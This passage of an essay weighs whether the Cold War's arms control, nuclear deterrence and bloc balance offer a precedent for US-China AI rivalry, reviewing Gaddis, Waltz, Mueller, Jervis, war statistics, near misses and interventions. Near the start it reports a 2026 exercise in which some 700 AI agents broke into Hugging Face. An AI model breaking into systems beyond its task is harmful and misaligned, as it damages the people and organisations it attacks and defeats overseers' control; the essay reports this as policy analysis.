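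The closest Cold War precedent for a US-China channel on AI incidents is a 1971 agreement in which the superpowers promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Each government owned all of its own warheads and could expect to hear of an accident, whereas private companies run most advanced AI systems. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, published by the US government broadcaster VOA, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might qualify. The article describes a 2026 case in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during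 a safety exercise.

A prompt warning could stop one government from mistaking another's accident for an attack, but only if the warning is believed. A government that had attacked on purpose would also have good reason to call it an accident. Inspections or shared technical records could help distinguish the two, but the announced channel includes neither.

In November Bessent said the dialogue had been established, the channel was being set up, and he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. After the Shenzhen meeting he added that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should never take major military actions on its own. This commitment goes further than the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the talks included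 it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because inspectors, who can count missiles, would find little evidence of whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

None of these announced results limits either country's computing power, models or weapons. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead in AI and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The American position resembles Nixon's in Maurer's account. Washington has kept its advantage in chips out of the negotiations, and in the week of the Shenzhen meeting it moved to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI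 Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports.

The Moscow-Washington hotline was set up in 1963, nine years before the first limits on missiles, so a modest start to arms control need not mean failure. But when those limits came in 1972, the Soviet Union had caught up in launchers, and both sides had weapons they were willing to trade. Talks can also stop, as they did after American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

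## Did deterrence keep the two blocs from war?

The third premise of the argument from precedent depends mostly on nuclear deterrence, because arms control and the doctrine of peaceful coexistence both owed much to it. The superpowers never fought a general war, and many people conclude that nuclear weapons prevented one. Historians and political scientists have disputed that conclusion since the 1980s, because two countries at peace may lack a good enough reason to fight.

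### The case for a nuclear peace

The American historian John Lewis Gaddis named the period in a 1986 article, "The Long Peace", which he reprinted in a book of the same title a year later. He thought the peace had arisen from the rivalry "without anyone's having designed it", a phrase quoted in History News Network's *The Myth of the Liberal Order*. Gaddis credited several influences besides the bomb, as Joseph Shattan's review *The Long Peace, by John Lewis Gaddis* points out. The superpowers were far apart and traded little, so they had fewer everyday quarrels than neighbours do, and each could use satellites to check that the other was not preparing a surprise attack. But he gave nuclear weapons a large share of the credit, because after Hiroshima governments found it much harder to imagine a short and glorious war than they had in 1914.

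The political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, gave two reasons why the blocs avoided war. The first was bipolarity. In a world with only two great powers, each knows who threatens it and relies mainly on its own forces. In 1978 the Soviet Union paid for over 90 per cent of the Warsaw Pact's military spending and the United States for about 60 per cent of NATO's, so neither depended much on its allies. The second was nuclear weapons, which make the consequences of mistakes far worse. Waltz contrasted the Cuban missile crisis with the Crimean War, which Britain and France entered in 1854 with vague plans, expecting an easy victory.

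Waltz's two causes of peace, bipolarity and nuclear weapons, both date from the 1940s, so the Cold War alone cannot show which of them mattered. Bipolarity ended in 1991, but the United States and Russia have still not fought each other, even after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and NATO countries armed Ukraine. That points to the weapons, or to some other cause that outlasted the Soviet Union.

### Whether the peace needed the bomb

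In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), John Mueller argued that the postwar world might well have turned out much the same without the bomb. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and most who had lived through it dreaded another. The United States and the Soviet Union had emerged dominant in their own spheres, with no grievance worth a third world war. Soviet ideology favoured subversion and revolution over direct conquest. Both governments also believed that a small war could easily become a huge one, which was frightening enough even without nuclear weapons.

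Mueller doubted that the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe quickly, but thought that even if it could have, American industry would have deterred an attack. During the Second World War the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots while fighting Germany and Japan. Stalin judged countries by production figures, and could expect American factories to supply a long war against him. Mueller compared nuclear and conventional war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and the fifth. The higher jump is more terrifying, he wrote, but anyone who finds life even minimally satisfying is very unlikely to try either. He also pointed out that the vast American lead in atomic weapons had not stopped Stalin from approving, or at least accepting, the invasion of South Korea in 1950.

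Robert Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), argued that the difference between conventional and nuclear war matters a great deal. Most Germans and Japanese survived their defeat in the Second World War, and many later prospered. The Allies won and survived as countries. Jervis suggested that Soviet leaders might even have considered the war worth its losses for the power it brought them. Conventional wars can also be short, as Germany showed in 1940 and Israel in 1967, so without the bomb each side would have kept looking for a way to win quickly. Governments have time to negotiate in a slow war, but a nuclear war could destroy both countries within hours or days.

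Jervis is more convincing about leaders who expect a quick victory, because American factories deter only leaders who expect a long war. But he agreed with Mueller that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied with its position, and that Hitler was exceptional in his willingness to risk a ruinous war for world domination. If they are right, there was less aggression for deterrence to prevent than people who cite it as a precedent assume.

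Mueller accepted that the bomb might help if a fanatic took over a great power, or if a government feared it was about to lose an arms race catastrophically. Rivals who have to share the world for centuries will probably face such situations at some point. Jervis doubted that even a secure second-strike capability would always restrain a government that found its situation intolerable. Deterrence might therefore be unreliable in the only situations where it is needed.

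If Mueller is right, rich countries should have stopped fighting each other whether or not they had nuclear weapons. He found almost no wars among the 48 wealthiest countries after 1945, and France and Germany, enemies for generations, lost all interest in fighting each other. But most of these countries were allied to a nuclear superpower or under its control, so the superpowers' weapons may have kept the peace among them. His older examples avoid this problem because they predate nuclear weapons. The Netherlands withdrew from great-power politics in 1713 and Sweden in 1721, although each had a larger army than Britain in 1710. Still, neither country faced a rival like the Soviet Union.

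### The four years of American monopoly

Until August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, so its leaders had no nuclear retaliation to fear. If that fear were the only thing that restrains a great power, the United States would have been most likely to attack in these years. In April 1948 Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador that the West should order the Soviet Union out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze its cities if it refused. Truman made no such threat. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that June, he sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and supplied the city by air.

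The United States may have shown restraint because it had too few bombs. Its stockpile was 2 at the end of 1945, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Crews needed days to assemble each bomb, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people, far fewer than the Soviet Union had lost in the Second World War. They expected it to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but not to force a surrender. If the small stockpile explains the restraint, the years of American nuclear monopoly show little about how a state with a decisive advantage would behave.

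Soviet conventional strength is another explanation for American restraint. Harmon's committee did not think the bombing would stop Soviet armies from advancing into Western Europe. General Omar Bradley, whom Mueller cites, called preventive war folly because it would lead to an "extended, bloody and horrible" struggle like the Second World War. Historians have since questioned whether the Soviet army was as strong as Americans believed, but American leaders acted on that belief. On this account, a conventional threat to allies deterred the United States before the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons. That supports Mueller's claim that the peace did not need the bomb, though it is still an example of deterrence.

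Americans also had moral and political reasons not to attack. Truman told his advisers in July 1948 that the bomb was used to wipe out women and children, not for military purposes, and that they had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Voters wanted the troops home, and the armed forces shrank from 12 million in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to compel peace. Truman's government disowned the speech, and in a broadcast days later Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators". If such scruples kept the peace, then peace depended on who had the bomb, and nobody knows what Stalin would have done with a monopoly.

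The early 1950s help to separate these explanations. By 1954 the United States had about 1,700 warheads and the Soviet Union perhaps 150, so a shortage of bombs no longer explained American restraint. That year a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States consider provoking a war before Soviet forces grew stronger. Eisenhower rejected the idea. He asked what anyone would do with a victory that left the land from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. Soviet bombers could already devastate Western Europe and perhaps reach a few American cities, so his restraint does not prove that scruples alone would have been enough to prevent war. But his question would have applied even if the Soviet Union had had no bombs.

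The American nuclear monopoly is the nearest precedent for a country that is temporarily far ahead in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival could gain a decisive advantage. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, but think the risk would rise sharply if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its monopoly, but this offers limited reassurance. Its leaders thought they had more time than they did, and they could not have disarmed the Soviet Union with the bomb.

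### What the war statistics can show

In 1991 the political scientist Jack Levy calculated that, if great powers had gone on fighting as often as in the previous five centuries, the chance of no war between them from 1945 to 1989 would have been about 0.005. At that rate, a new great-power war would have begun roughly every eight years. On this evidence the long peace seems too unusual to explain without a special cause, such as nuclear weapons.

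Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, dispute this by counting periods of peace between pairs of major powers. Between 1816 and 2000 they found 2,660 years in which a pair was at peace, and 881 overlapping stretches of 42 years, the length of the Cold War by their dating. They conclude that the chance of such a peace between two major powers is about one in three. Britain and France account for 84 of the stretches, having avoided war with each other from 1816 to 1940 despite arms races and British fears of invasion. The paper's table also lists 40 stretches of 42 years for Britain and Japan within a single decade, which is impossible. Without these, the chance is about 32 per cent.

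Levy asked how often all the great powers were at peace at once, and Siverson and Ward asked how often any two of them were, so both figures can be right. The answer also depends on whether the Korean War, in which the United States, Britain and France fought China, counts as a war between major powers. It does if China is treated as a major power from 1950, as in the standard dataset. Major powers were then at war for 8.25 of 628 pair-years between 1947 and 1989, or 1.3 per cent, compared with 6.5 of 1,476, or 0.4 per cent, between 1816 and 1913. By this measure, war between major powers was three times as frequent during the long peace as in the nineteenth century. However, the argument from precedent is about the superpowers, which did not openly fight each other in Korea.

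In "Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars" (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset examined 95 wars between states of every kind that began between 1823 and 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. He classed roughly the deadliest quarter as large. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, one every 6.2 years on average, and five after that, one every 12.8 years. Clauset then simulated a world in which the underlying risk of war never changed, drawing the timing and size of wars at random from the historical patterns. In these simulations, quiet periods like the postwar one were not unusual. He estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant change.

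A simpler calculation gives a similar impression. If large wars start at random at the whole period's average rate of one every 7.5 years, the chance of five or fewer in 64 years is about 15 per cent. At the higher pre-1940 rate, it is about 5 per cent.

Clauset showed only that the data cannot yet confirm a change, so one may still have occurred. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), he warns that there are few large wars to judge by and that opposing trends may hide a real change in what causes wars. He also suggests that whatever reduces war in the short term may promote it later, through feedback or a backlash. A deterrent that prevented most wars but made the remaining ones far more destructive would be an example.

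Other researchers compare pairs of states with and without nuclear weapons. Robert Rauchhaus's "Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis" (2009) examined pairs year by year from 1885 to 2000 and found that two nuclear states were much less likely to fight a war but more likely to clash at lower levels. In "Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict" (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller objected that earlier work implied a war between two nuclear states was some 2.7 million times less likely. Standard models can produce such absurd figures when a group contains almost no wars. Using methods they considered more suitable, Bell and Miller found no significant difference in the risk of war.

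Too few pairs of nuclear states have existed to settle the question. Suppose these pairs have coexisted for a combined 500 years, and that an ordinary pair of countries goes to war once in 5,000 years. Even if nuclear weapons had no effect, the chance of no war in that time would be about 90 per cent. But if bitter rivals would otherwise fight once a century, the chance would be less than 1 per cent, and a peaceful record would be strong evidence for deterrence. The result depends on how likely war would have been without the weapons, which Mueller and Jervis disagree about.

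### Whether leaders believed in mutual destruction

The American and Soviet governments kept building weapons that could destroy each other's forces, which they had little reason to do if they had accepted that neither could escape retaliation. In "Stalking the Secure Second Strike" (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green describe a large American effort to find the Soviet weapons most likely to survive an attack. The US Navy listened for Soviet missile submarines with microphones on the seabed and sent its own submarines to follow them. In 1978 the USS *Batfish* trailed one for 44 days, apparently undetected. American intelligence also used radio signals and other sources to track mobile missiles on land.

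Soviet missile submarines could often be found, which complicates the usual account of mutual assured destruction because most people assumed submarines were the safe part of the retaliatory force. There is no public evidence, however, that the United States could have sunk all of them at once. The Soviet navy kept its newer missile submarines near its own coast and used other ships to protect them. In 1986 the head of the US Navy openly described attacking missile submarines there early in a war.

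Green's *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) argues that American leaders thought the nuclear balance was easier to upset than the theory implied, and expected the United States to have the advantage in a competition over the quality of weapons. In a 2017 article, he and Long argue that Soviet leaders in the 1980s doubted that their own forces could retaliate. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make a more general argument in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). They agree that nuclear weapons are excellent at deterring attack, but argue that a secure arsenal is hard to build and that a rival can make it vulnerable again, so it made sense for governments to keep competing.

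Defenders of mutual deterrence can reply that a government may seek an advantage without believing it has one. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a small surprise attack on the few Soviet weapons that could reach the United States. Kennedy questioned his commanders about a first strike but did not order one. Two years later he asked his military planners whether American losses would be unacceptable even if the United States struck first, and they said yes. The armed services also had their own reasons to want new weapons, and presidents needed to convince European allies that the United States would defend them. Jervis considered the pursuit of nuclear superiority illogical, so for him the continuing arms race showed bad policy rather than a flaw in the theory.

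The evidence on counterforce weakens the idea that the two sides reached a secure balance and could then relax. Each had to spend heavily to keep its weapons hidden while trying to find the other's. But they stayed at peace even while leaders on both sides doubted that their forces were safe. Deterrence can explain this if Brodie was right that a good chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Mueller's explanation, that neither side wanted a major war anyway, fits the same facts.

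### Three near misses

The weapons also created ways for an unwanted war to start. *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, an article from the American think tank Brookings, credits human judgement with preventing disaster in three episodes. The documents support some parts of these stories better than others.

In October 1962, according to Brookings, almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Recordings of the meetings show many of them moving towards a blockade within days, though the Joint Chiefs still favoured an attack. The advisers did not know that the Soviet Union had about 42,000 troops on the island, far more than American intelligence estimated, and nearly a hundred tactical nuclear warheads. On 27 October Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and another strayed over Siberia.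 Kennedy remarked that "there is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word".

The same day, American destroyers dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later said that the exhausted captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo and that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer, helped to calm him. Other Soviet submariners doubted that the captain ever came close to firing. The torpedo is well documented, but accounts of the argument on board come from the memories of a few people, recorded decades later.

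Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. But Mueller quotes the researchers David Welch and James Blight, who put the odds of the Americans going to war at "next to zero" because Kennedy was prepared to make embarrassing concessions to avoid it. Their argument is convincing about Kennedy's intentions, but it is little evidence of what a submarine captain might have done under attack.

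On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered it. Nobody seriously disputes the false alarm or Petrov's decision, but it is less clear that he prevented a war. He had no authority to launch anything. His superiors would have had to believe the warning and pass it on, and political leaders would have had to decide to launch, while ground radar would have shown no missiles. He did remove one danger at a time when Soviet leaders were especially suspicious.

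In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. According to Brookings, Soviet intelligence saw aircraft being loaded with what turned out to be dummy warheads, and Soviet forces loaded real ones in response. The American general Leonard Perroots advised against raising the alert level of US forces in return. A secret review for the president in 1990, published in 2015, concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Other evidence suggests less danger. In 1984 American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders had not seen a real risk of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles, using Warsaw Pact archives, argued in "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020) that Soviet commanders knew they were watching an exercise. The Soviet alert did happen, but it is unclear how frightened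 the people who ordered it were.

*How Dangerous?* (Gavin, 2020) suggests that the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war. In 1988, Mueller was reassured by a quarter-century without a serious crisis, but the public did not learn until the 1990s of Petrov's false alarm, in which a satellite mistook sunlight for missiles. Mueller's argument is also mainly about wars that leaders choose, and a false alarm can happen even when neither government has any reason to fight. The political scientist Scott Sagan used military accidents to challenge Waltz's confidence in deterrence. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, in The National Interest, summarises their debate as one between Waltz's claim that the spread of nuclear weapons "may be better" and Sagan's that it "will be worse". Sagan's examples do not show that deterrence made war more likely overall, because the bomb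 may have prevented several deliberate wars for each accident it risked.

The near misses do not establish how likely nuclear war was, so historians who agree on nearly all the facts could still disagree widely about the risk. If each of these three episodes had a one-in-ten chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of at least one war was 27 per cent. At one in a hundred each, it was 3 per cent.

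### How much a peaceful record proves

If the risk of war is r each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, the chance of avoiding war for n years is (1 − r)^n. The table gives this chance for the length of the Cold War, three centuries and a millennium.

| Yearly risk of war | 45 years | 300 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 97% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 74% | 37% |
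| 1% | 64% | 5% | Under 0.01% |
| 2% | 40% | 0.2% | Practically zero |
| 5% | 10% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The absence of war between the superpowers is weak evidence that the danger was low. Even with a 2 per cent risk of war each year, they would have had about a 40 per cent chance of staying at peace for 45 years. Suppose someone in 1945 had thought yearly risks of 0.1, 1, 2 and 5 per cent equally likely. After 45 years without war, that person should put the probability that the yearly risk was 0.1 per cent at about 46 per cent, 1 per cent at 30, 2 per cent at 19 and 5 per cent at 5. The peaceful record largely rules out a yearly risk of 5 per cent, but leaves about even odds that the risk was 1 per cent or more.

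Survivorship weakens the evidence further. A nuclear war would have left fewer people to study the record, so those who do study it are more likely to live in a world that escaped one. If a war would have halved the number of observers, a 5 per cent yearly risk would give a randomly chosen observer about an 18 per cent chance, instead of 10 per cent, of finding that 45 years had passed without nuclear war. Philosophers disagree about whether this correction is legitimate, and it is small unless a war would have killed nearly everyone.

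Rendall and colleagues call it a "statistical near-certainty" that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. That follows if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, however small, but the risk could keep falling. It was probably higher in 1962 than in 1972. If it started at 1 per cent a year and halved every 20 years, the chance of avoiding war forever would be about 75 per cent. The risk could also rise as new weapons or new nuclear powers appeared. A long reflection would depend on governments continuing to reduce the danger for centuries, and the Cold War was too short to show that they can.

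A 1,000-year deliberation would have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding such a war only if the yearly risk were about one in 9,500 or lower. The 81 years since 1945 are too short a period to show whether the risk is that low. Even if it were 3.6 per cent a year, more than 300 times higher, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 81 years without such a war.

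## What the balance protected, and what kind of pluralism it was

The fourth premise of the argument from precedent is that the Cold War balance produced a pluralism worth having. Whether it did depends on whose values the balance protected, not only on how long the peace lasted. The two superpowers, the smaller states in their blocs and the rest of the world experienced it very differently.

### The superpowers at home

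The United States and the Soviet Union gained the most. Neither was invaded after 1945, and each kept its institutions until its own people changed them. Freedom from invasion mattered especially to Soviet leaders, because Germany had invaded twice since 1914.

But the balance protected governments from each other and did little for people whose own government mistreated them. When Stalin died in 1953, Soviet camps and penal colonies held about 2.5 million prisoners, and no outside power could have freed them without risking a world war. Fear of the rival also made governments less tolerant at home. In 1951 the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the overthrow of the government, and in 1956 West Germany's constitutional court banned the country's Communist Party. These penalties were far milder than Soviet ones. A West German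 socialist could still publish, campaign and win office, as Willy Brandt did in 1969, while a Soviet liberal could do none of this.

### Inside the blocs

On 23 October 1956 students and workers in Budapest rose against their communist government. Imre Nagy, a reforming communist, became prime minister and promised a return to competing parties. On 1 November he declared Hungary neutral and announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The Soviet army attacked in force three days later, and the government it installed hanged Nagy in 1958. A declassified American study published by the National Security Archive cites one count of 2,000 Hungarians killed, 17,000 wounded, 13,000 imprisoned or deported and 229 executed. It also cites a source that puts imprisonments at 26,000 and executions at up to 600. More than 700 Soviet soldiers died. Nearly 200,000 people fled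 Hungary, out of a population of just under ten million.

Before the main attack, Eisenhower said in his *Radio and Television Report to the American People* (1956) that the United States did not see new governments in Eastern Europe as potential military allies. He meant to calm Soviet leaders, but they could also conclude that no American army would oppose them. A Defense Department history posted by the National Security Archive (2017) describes his policy as "keeping the pot boiling" in Eastern Europe without letting it "boil over" into a possible nuclear conflict.

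Twelve years later Czechoslovakia's own Communist leaders, under Alexander Dubček, abolished censorship, eased travel restrictions and curbed the secret police. They kept the country in the Warsaw Pact, hoping to avoid Hungary's fate. Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops invaded anyway on the night of 20 August 1968, and more than a hundred civilians died in the following months. Dubček lost his post in 1969, and his successors expelled over 300,000 people from the party.

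In May 1968 Eugene Rostow, a senior State Department official, had proposed warning Moscow against using force. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, rejected the idea with the words "No action", which gave *No Action* its title. President Johnson told Richard Nixon, in a conversation transcribed by the Miller Center, that the Soviets had said in their message announcing the invasion that it did not affect the national interest of the United States. The United States replied that it did have an interest in Berlin, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Notes of the 590th Meeting of the National Security Council*. On History.com, Frommer quotes a New York Times report that officials thought neither side could move across the line in Europe "without risking World War III".

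Nuclear weapons were only one reason the United States did not intervene in Hungary in 1956. Hungary has no coast and did not border any NATO country, and the Soviet army was already there. But the risk of nuclear war made a rescue close to unthinkable, and Soviet leaders could count on that. Deterrence therefore protected Soviet control of Eastern Europe as well as the Soviet Union itself.

A month after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the Soviet party newspaper, Pravda, explained it in *The International Obligations of Socialist Countries* (Kovalev, 1968). Kovalev granted that every Communist party was free to choose its country's path, as long as the choice did not harm socialism at home, other socialist countries or the worldwide workers' movement. He argued that the struggle between capitalism and socialism divides the whole world, so a socialist country that calls itself neutral keeps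 its independence only because Soviet forces protect it. If Czechoslovakia left the bloc, he wrote, NATO troops might reach the Soviet border. He dismissed legal objections on the grounds that all law in a class society is class law, and concluded that the invaders were defending Czechoslovakia's sovereignty. A longer translation, *The Brezhnev Doctrine, 1968*, includes Lenin's remark that nobody living in a society can be free from it, which Kovalev applies to states.

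Brezhnev repeated the argument in Warsaw that November, and it became known as the Brezhnev Doctrine. Under it, a country could join the socialist camp but never leave, and Moscow decided whether a reform had gone too far. Neither bloc would back Czechs who wanted socialism without censorship.

The United States made a similar claim in its own region. In May 1965, after sending troops to the Dominican Republic, Johnson said that the American nations would not permit "another Communist government in the Western Hemisphere". More often, American governments acted in secret. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke searched archives for every American attempt to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989, and found 64 covert attempts and six open ones (*Covert Regime Change*, 2018). *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of the book, reports that 25 of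 the covert attempts brought an American-backed government to power and 39 failed.

In an earlier version of her count, *The U.S. tried to change other countries' governments 72 times*, O'Rourke (2016) reported that success among 66 covert operations varied by method. American-backed parties won in 75 per cent of the 16 countries where Washington interfered in elections, though many of those parties were already ahead in the polls. Nine of 14 coups succeeded, but only five of 36 attempts to arm rebels did.

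The United States launched 18 operations against hostile, mostly Soviet-aligned governments before its first success, the Soviet army's withdrawal from Afghanistan in 1989. It succeeded about half the time against governments that might become hostile or in regions it already dominated, and most often against weak democratic allies. So each superpower could discipline its own side but could rarely take a country from the other. This fits the argument's second premise, that neither bloc imposed its order on the other.

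*Rule by Secrecy* (2026), a review on an antiwar website of O'Rourke's book, reports her finding that the United States backed authoritarian forces in 44 of its 64 covert operations, which is at odds with a policy of spreading liberal democracy. She thinks that American leaders wanted security and allies, and that ideology was secondary. Ryan Grauer, one of the reviewers whom Rovner and colleagues brought together, finds this hard to reconcile with her evidence. He argues that a government that cares only about power should not much mind who governs a small country, and that a rational one should have stopped using a method that kept failing. He suggests that an almost pathological hostility to communism may explain American behavior. O'Rourke replies that the balance of power creates the motive, while leaders' beliefs about what works determine the choice of method. If she is right, the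 first premise, that each bloc wanted to spread its order, fits what American leaders said better than what they did, since the United States worked more consistently to keep communism out than to establish democracy.

No comparable count exists for Soviet covert operations, because the Russian archives are largely closed. The political scientist Dov Levin counted foreign interventions in elections between 1946 and 2000, both open and secret, and found 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. This does not show that Moscow was more restrained, because it had fewer competitive elections to interfere in and did not need to interfere in Eastern Europe.

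Countries' freedom also varied widely, both between the blocs and within them. In 1966 de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's joint military command and told American troops to leave, which they did. Hungary had tried to leave the Warsaw Pact in 1956, and Soviet troops crushed the attempt. For Western Europeans, the balance protected a real choice between conservative, liberal and socialist governments. Guatemalans and Chileans had that choice only as long as they did not elect governments Washington feared.

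### Everyone else

Nobody fired a shot over the blockade of West Berlin in 1948. That same year, Mao Zedong's army spent five months blockading Changchun, a Manchurian city held by the Chinese Nationalists. Between 120,000 and 200,000 people probably died there, according to The Nation's *In the Cold War's Bloodlands*, a review of a history by Paul Thomas Chamberlin.

Chamberlin's *The Cold War's Killing Fields* (2018) is the source of the most widely quoted total, more than 20 million deaths in wars and civil conflicts between 1945 and 1990. According to McCallum's *The Book of the Dead*, the number rests mainly on casualty databases that researchers keep in Uppsala and Oslo, and most of the dead were civilians. Seven in ten died in a belt of Asia running from Lebanon through Southeast Asia to Korea. The publisher's description of Chamberlin's book gives a total of more than 14 million,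 which is seven-tenths of 20 million, so it probably counts only that belt.

The table lists some of the largest conflicts, with estimates from The Nation, McCallum and the LSE lecture slides *The Third World's War* (2010). Several of the population shares are rough calculations based on each country's population at the time.

| Conflict | Estimated deaths | Share of population | What outside powers did |
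|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese civil war (1946–49) | 2 to 2.5 million | About 0.4% | Washington armed the Nationalists; the departing Soviet army helped Mao in Manchuria |
| Korea (1950–53) | About 3 million | About 10% | The United States and China fought; the Soviet Union sent arms and pilots |
| Indonesian massacres (1965–66) | About 500,000 | 0.5% | Washington sent covert aid and lists of suspected communists; Moscow sent weapons |
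| East Pakistan (1971) | Hundreds of thousands, perhaps a million | Up to 1.4% | The United States and China armed Pakistan |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge (1975–79) | 1.5 to 2 million | Nearly 25% | The United States had bombed the country heavily; China backed the Khmer Rouge |
| Guatemalan civil war (1960–96) | About 200,000 | About 3% | The United States had overthrown the government in 1954 and later backed the army |
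| Iran-Iraq War (1980–88) | About 680,000 | About 1.3% | Moscow armed Iraq; the Reagan administration supplied both sides |

McCallum objects that ranking conflicts by total deaths favours populous countries. Guatemala's war, which Chamberlin largely leaves out, killed about six times as large a share of the population as the Indonesian massacres did. The Soviet Union was willing to arm an Indonesian army that was slaughtering communists, which suggests that ideology had little to do with some of these decisions.

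Chamberlin argues that the superpowers started few of these wars but nearly always supplied troops, weapons or money that made the fighting worse. Koreans, for example, had been killing each other since 1948, and Kim Il-sung, the North Korean leader, took the initiative in invading the South. McCallum points out that similar wars were fought in the same parts of Asia in the mid-nineteenth century, when no superpowers existed to direct them. But the killing fell considerably after 1991, which is hard to explain if local quarrels were the whole cause.

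Nuclear deterrence is only partly to blame. The fighting in China and Korea came before both superpowers could reliably retaliate, so a nuclear stalemate cannot have pushed it there. Later, in Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan, the stability-instability paradox probably made intervening easier. The death toll also leaves out deaths that governments caused among their own people away from any battlefield. Estimates of deaths in the 1959–1961 famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward range from about 15 million to 45 million. Outsiders could offer the victims little except food, which Mao's government did not want.

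Some third countries did benefit from the rivalry. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan Dam in 1956, the Soviet Union eventually paid instead. India took aid from both sides. Yugoslavia broke with Stalin in 1948 and survived for four decades as a communist state outside the Soviet bloc, partly on Western money. Two rival patrons left more room for arrangements like Yugoslavia's than a single patron might have, at least for countries that both wanted as allies but could not control.

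### Whether anyone could still change their mind

A long reflection requires that people can be argued out of their values. Two closed camps that only shouted at each other would not allow that, even if they stayed at peace.

Rivalry sometimes made criticism more effective. In a December 1952 brief asking the Supreme Court to end racial segregation in schools, the Truman administration warned that discrimination provided "grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and raised doubts among friendly countries. Soviet propagandists had little sincere concern for black Americans, but they gave American officials a reason to act on a criticism that black Americans had been making for generations. Governments on both sides also paid to influence the debate. The Central Intelligence Agency, for instance, secretly funded the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an association of anti-communist intellectuals.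 When the funding was revealed in the 1960s, it weakened the association's claim to speak for free inquiry.

The Soviet side was much less open to outside argument, and one of the main openings came from an agreement its own leaders had sought. Nearly every European state, along with the United States and Canada, signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975. Brezhnev wanted it because it declared Europe's frontiers inviolable, including the ones Stalin had drawn. West Germany insisted on adding that states could still change their borders peacefully and by agreement. In return, the Soviet Union accepted the Act's seventh principle, respect for human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief, and a set of promises on family visits, travel and information. The Final Act was not a treaty, and no court could enforce it.

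Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told worried colleagues that they would remain masters in their own house, according to the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington. Many Americans thought the Helsinki agreement favored the Soviets, and the Wall Street Journal urged President Ford not to go to Helsinki. Soviet newspapers then printed the agreement in full. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to report violations of it. In January 1977 Czech and Slovak dissidents, among them the playwright Václav Havel, published Charter 77, which asked their government to keep promises it had already signed. This was a clever way to argue under a dictatorship, because they did not have to say that socialism was wrong.

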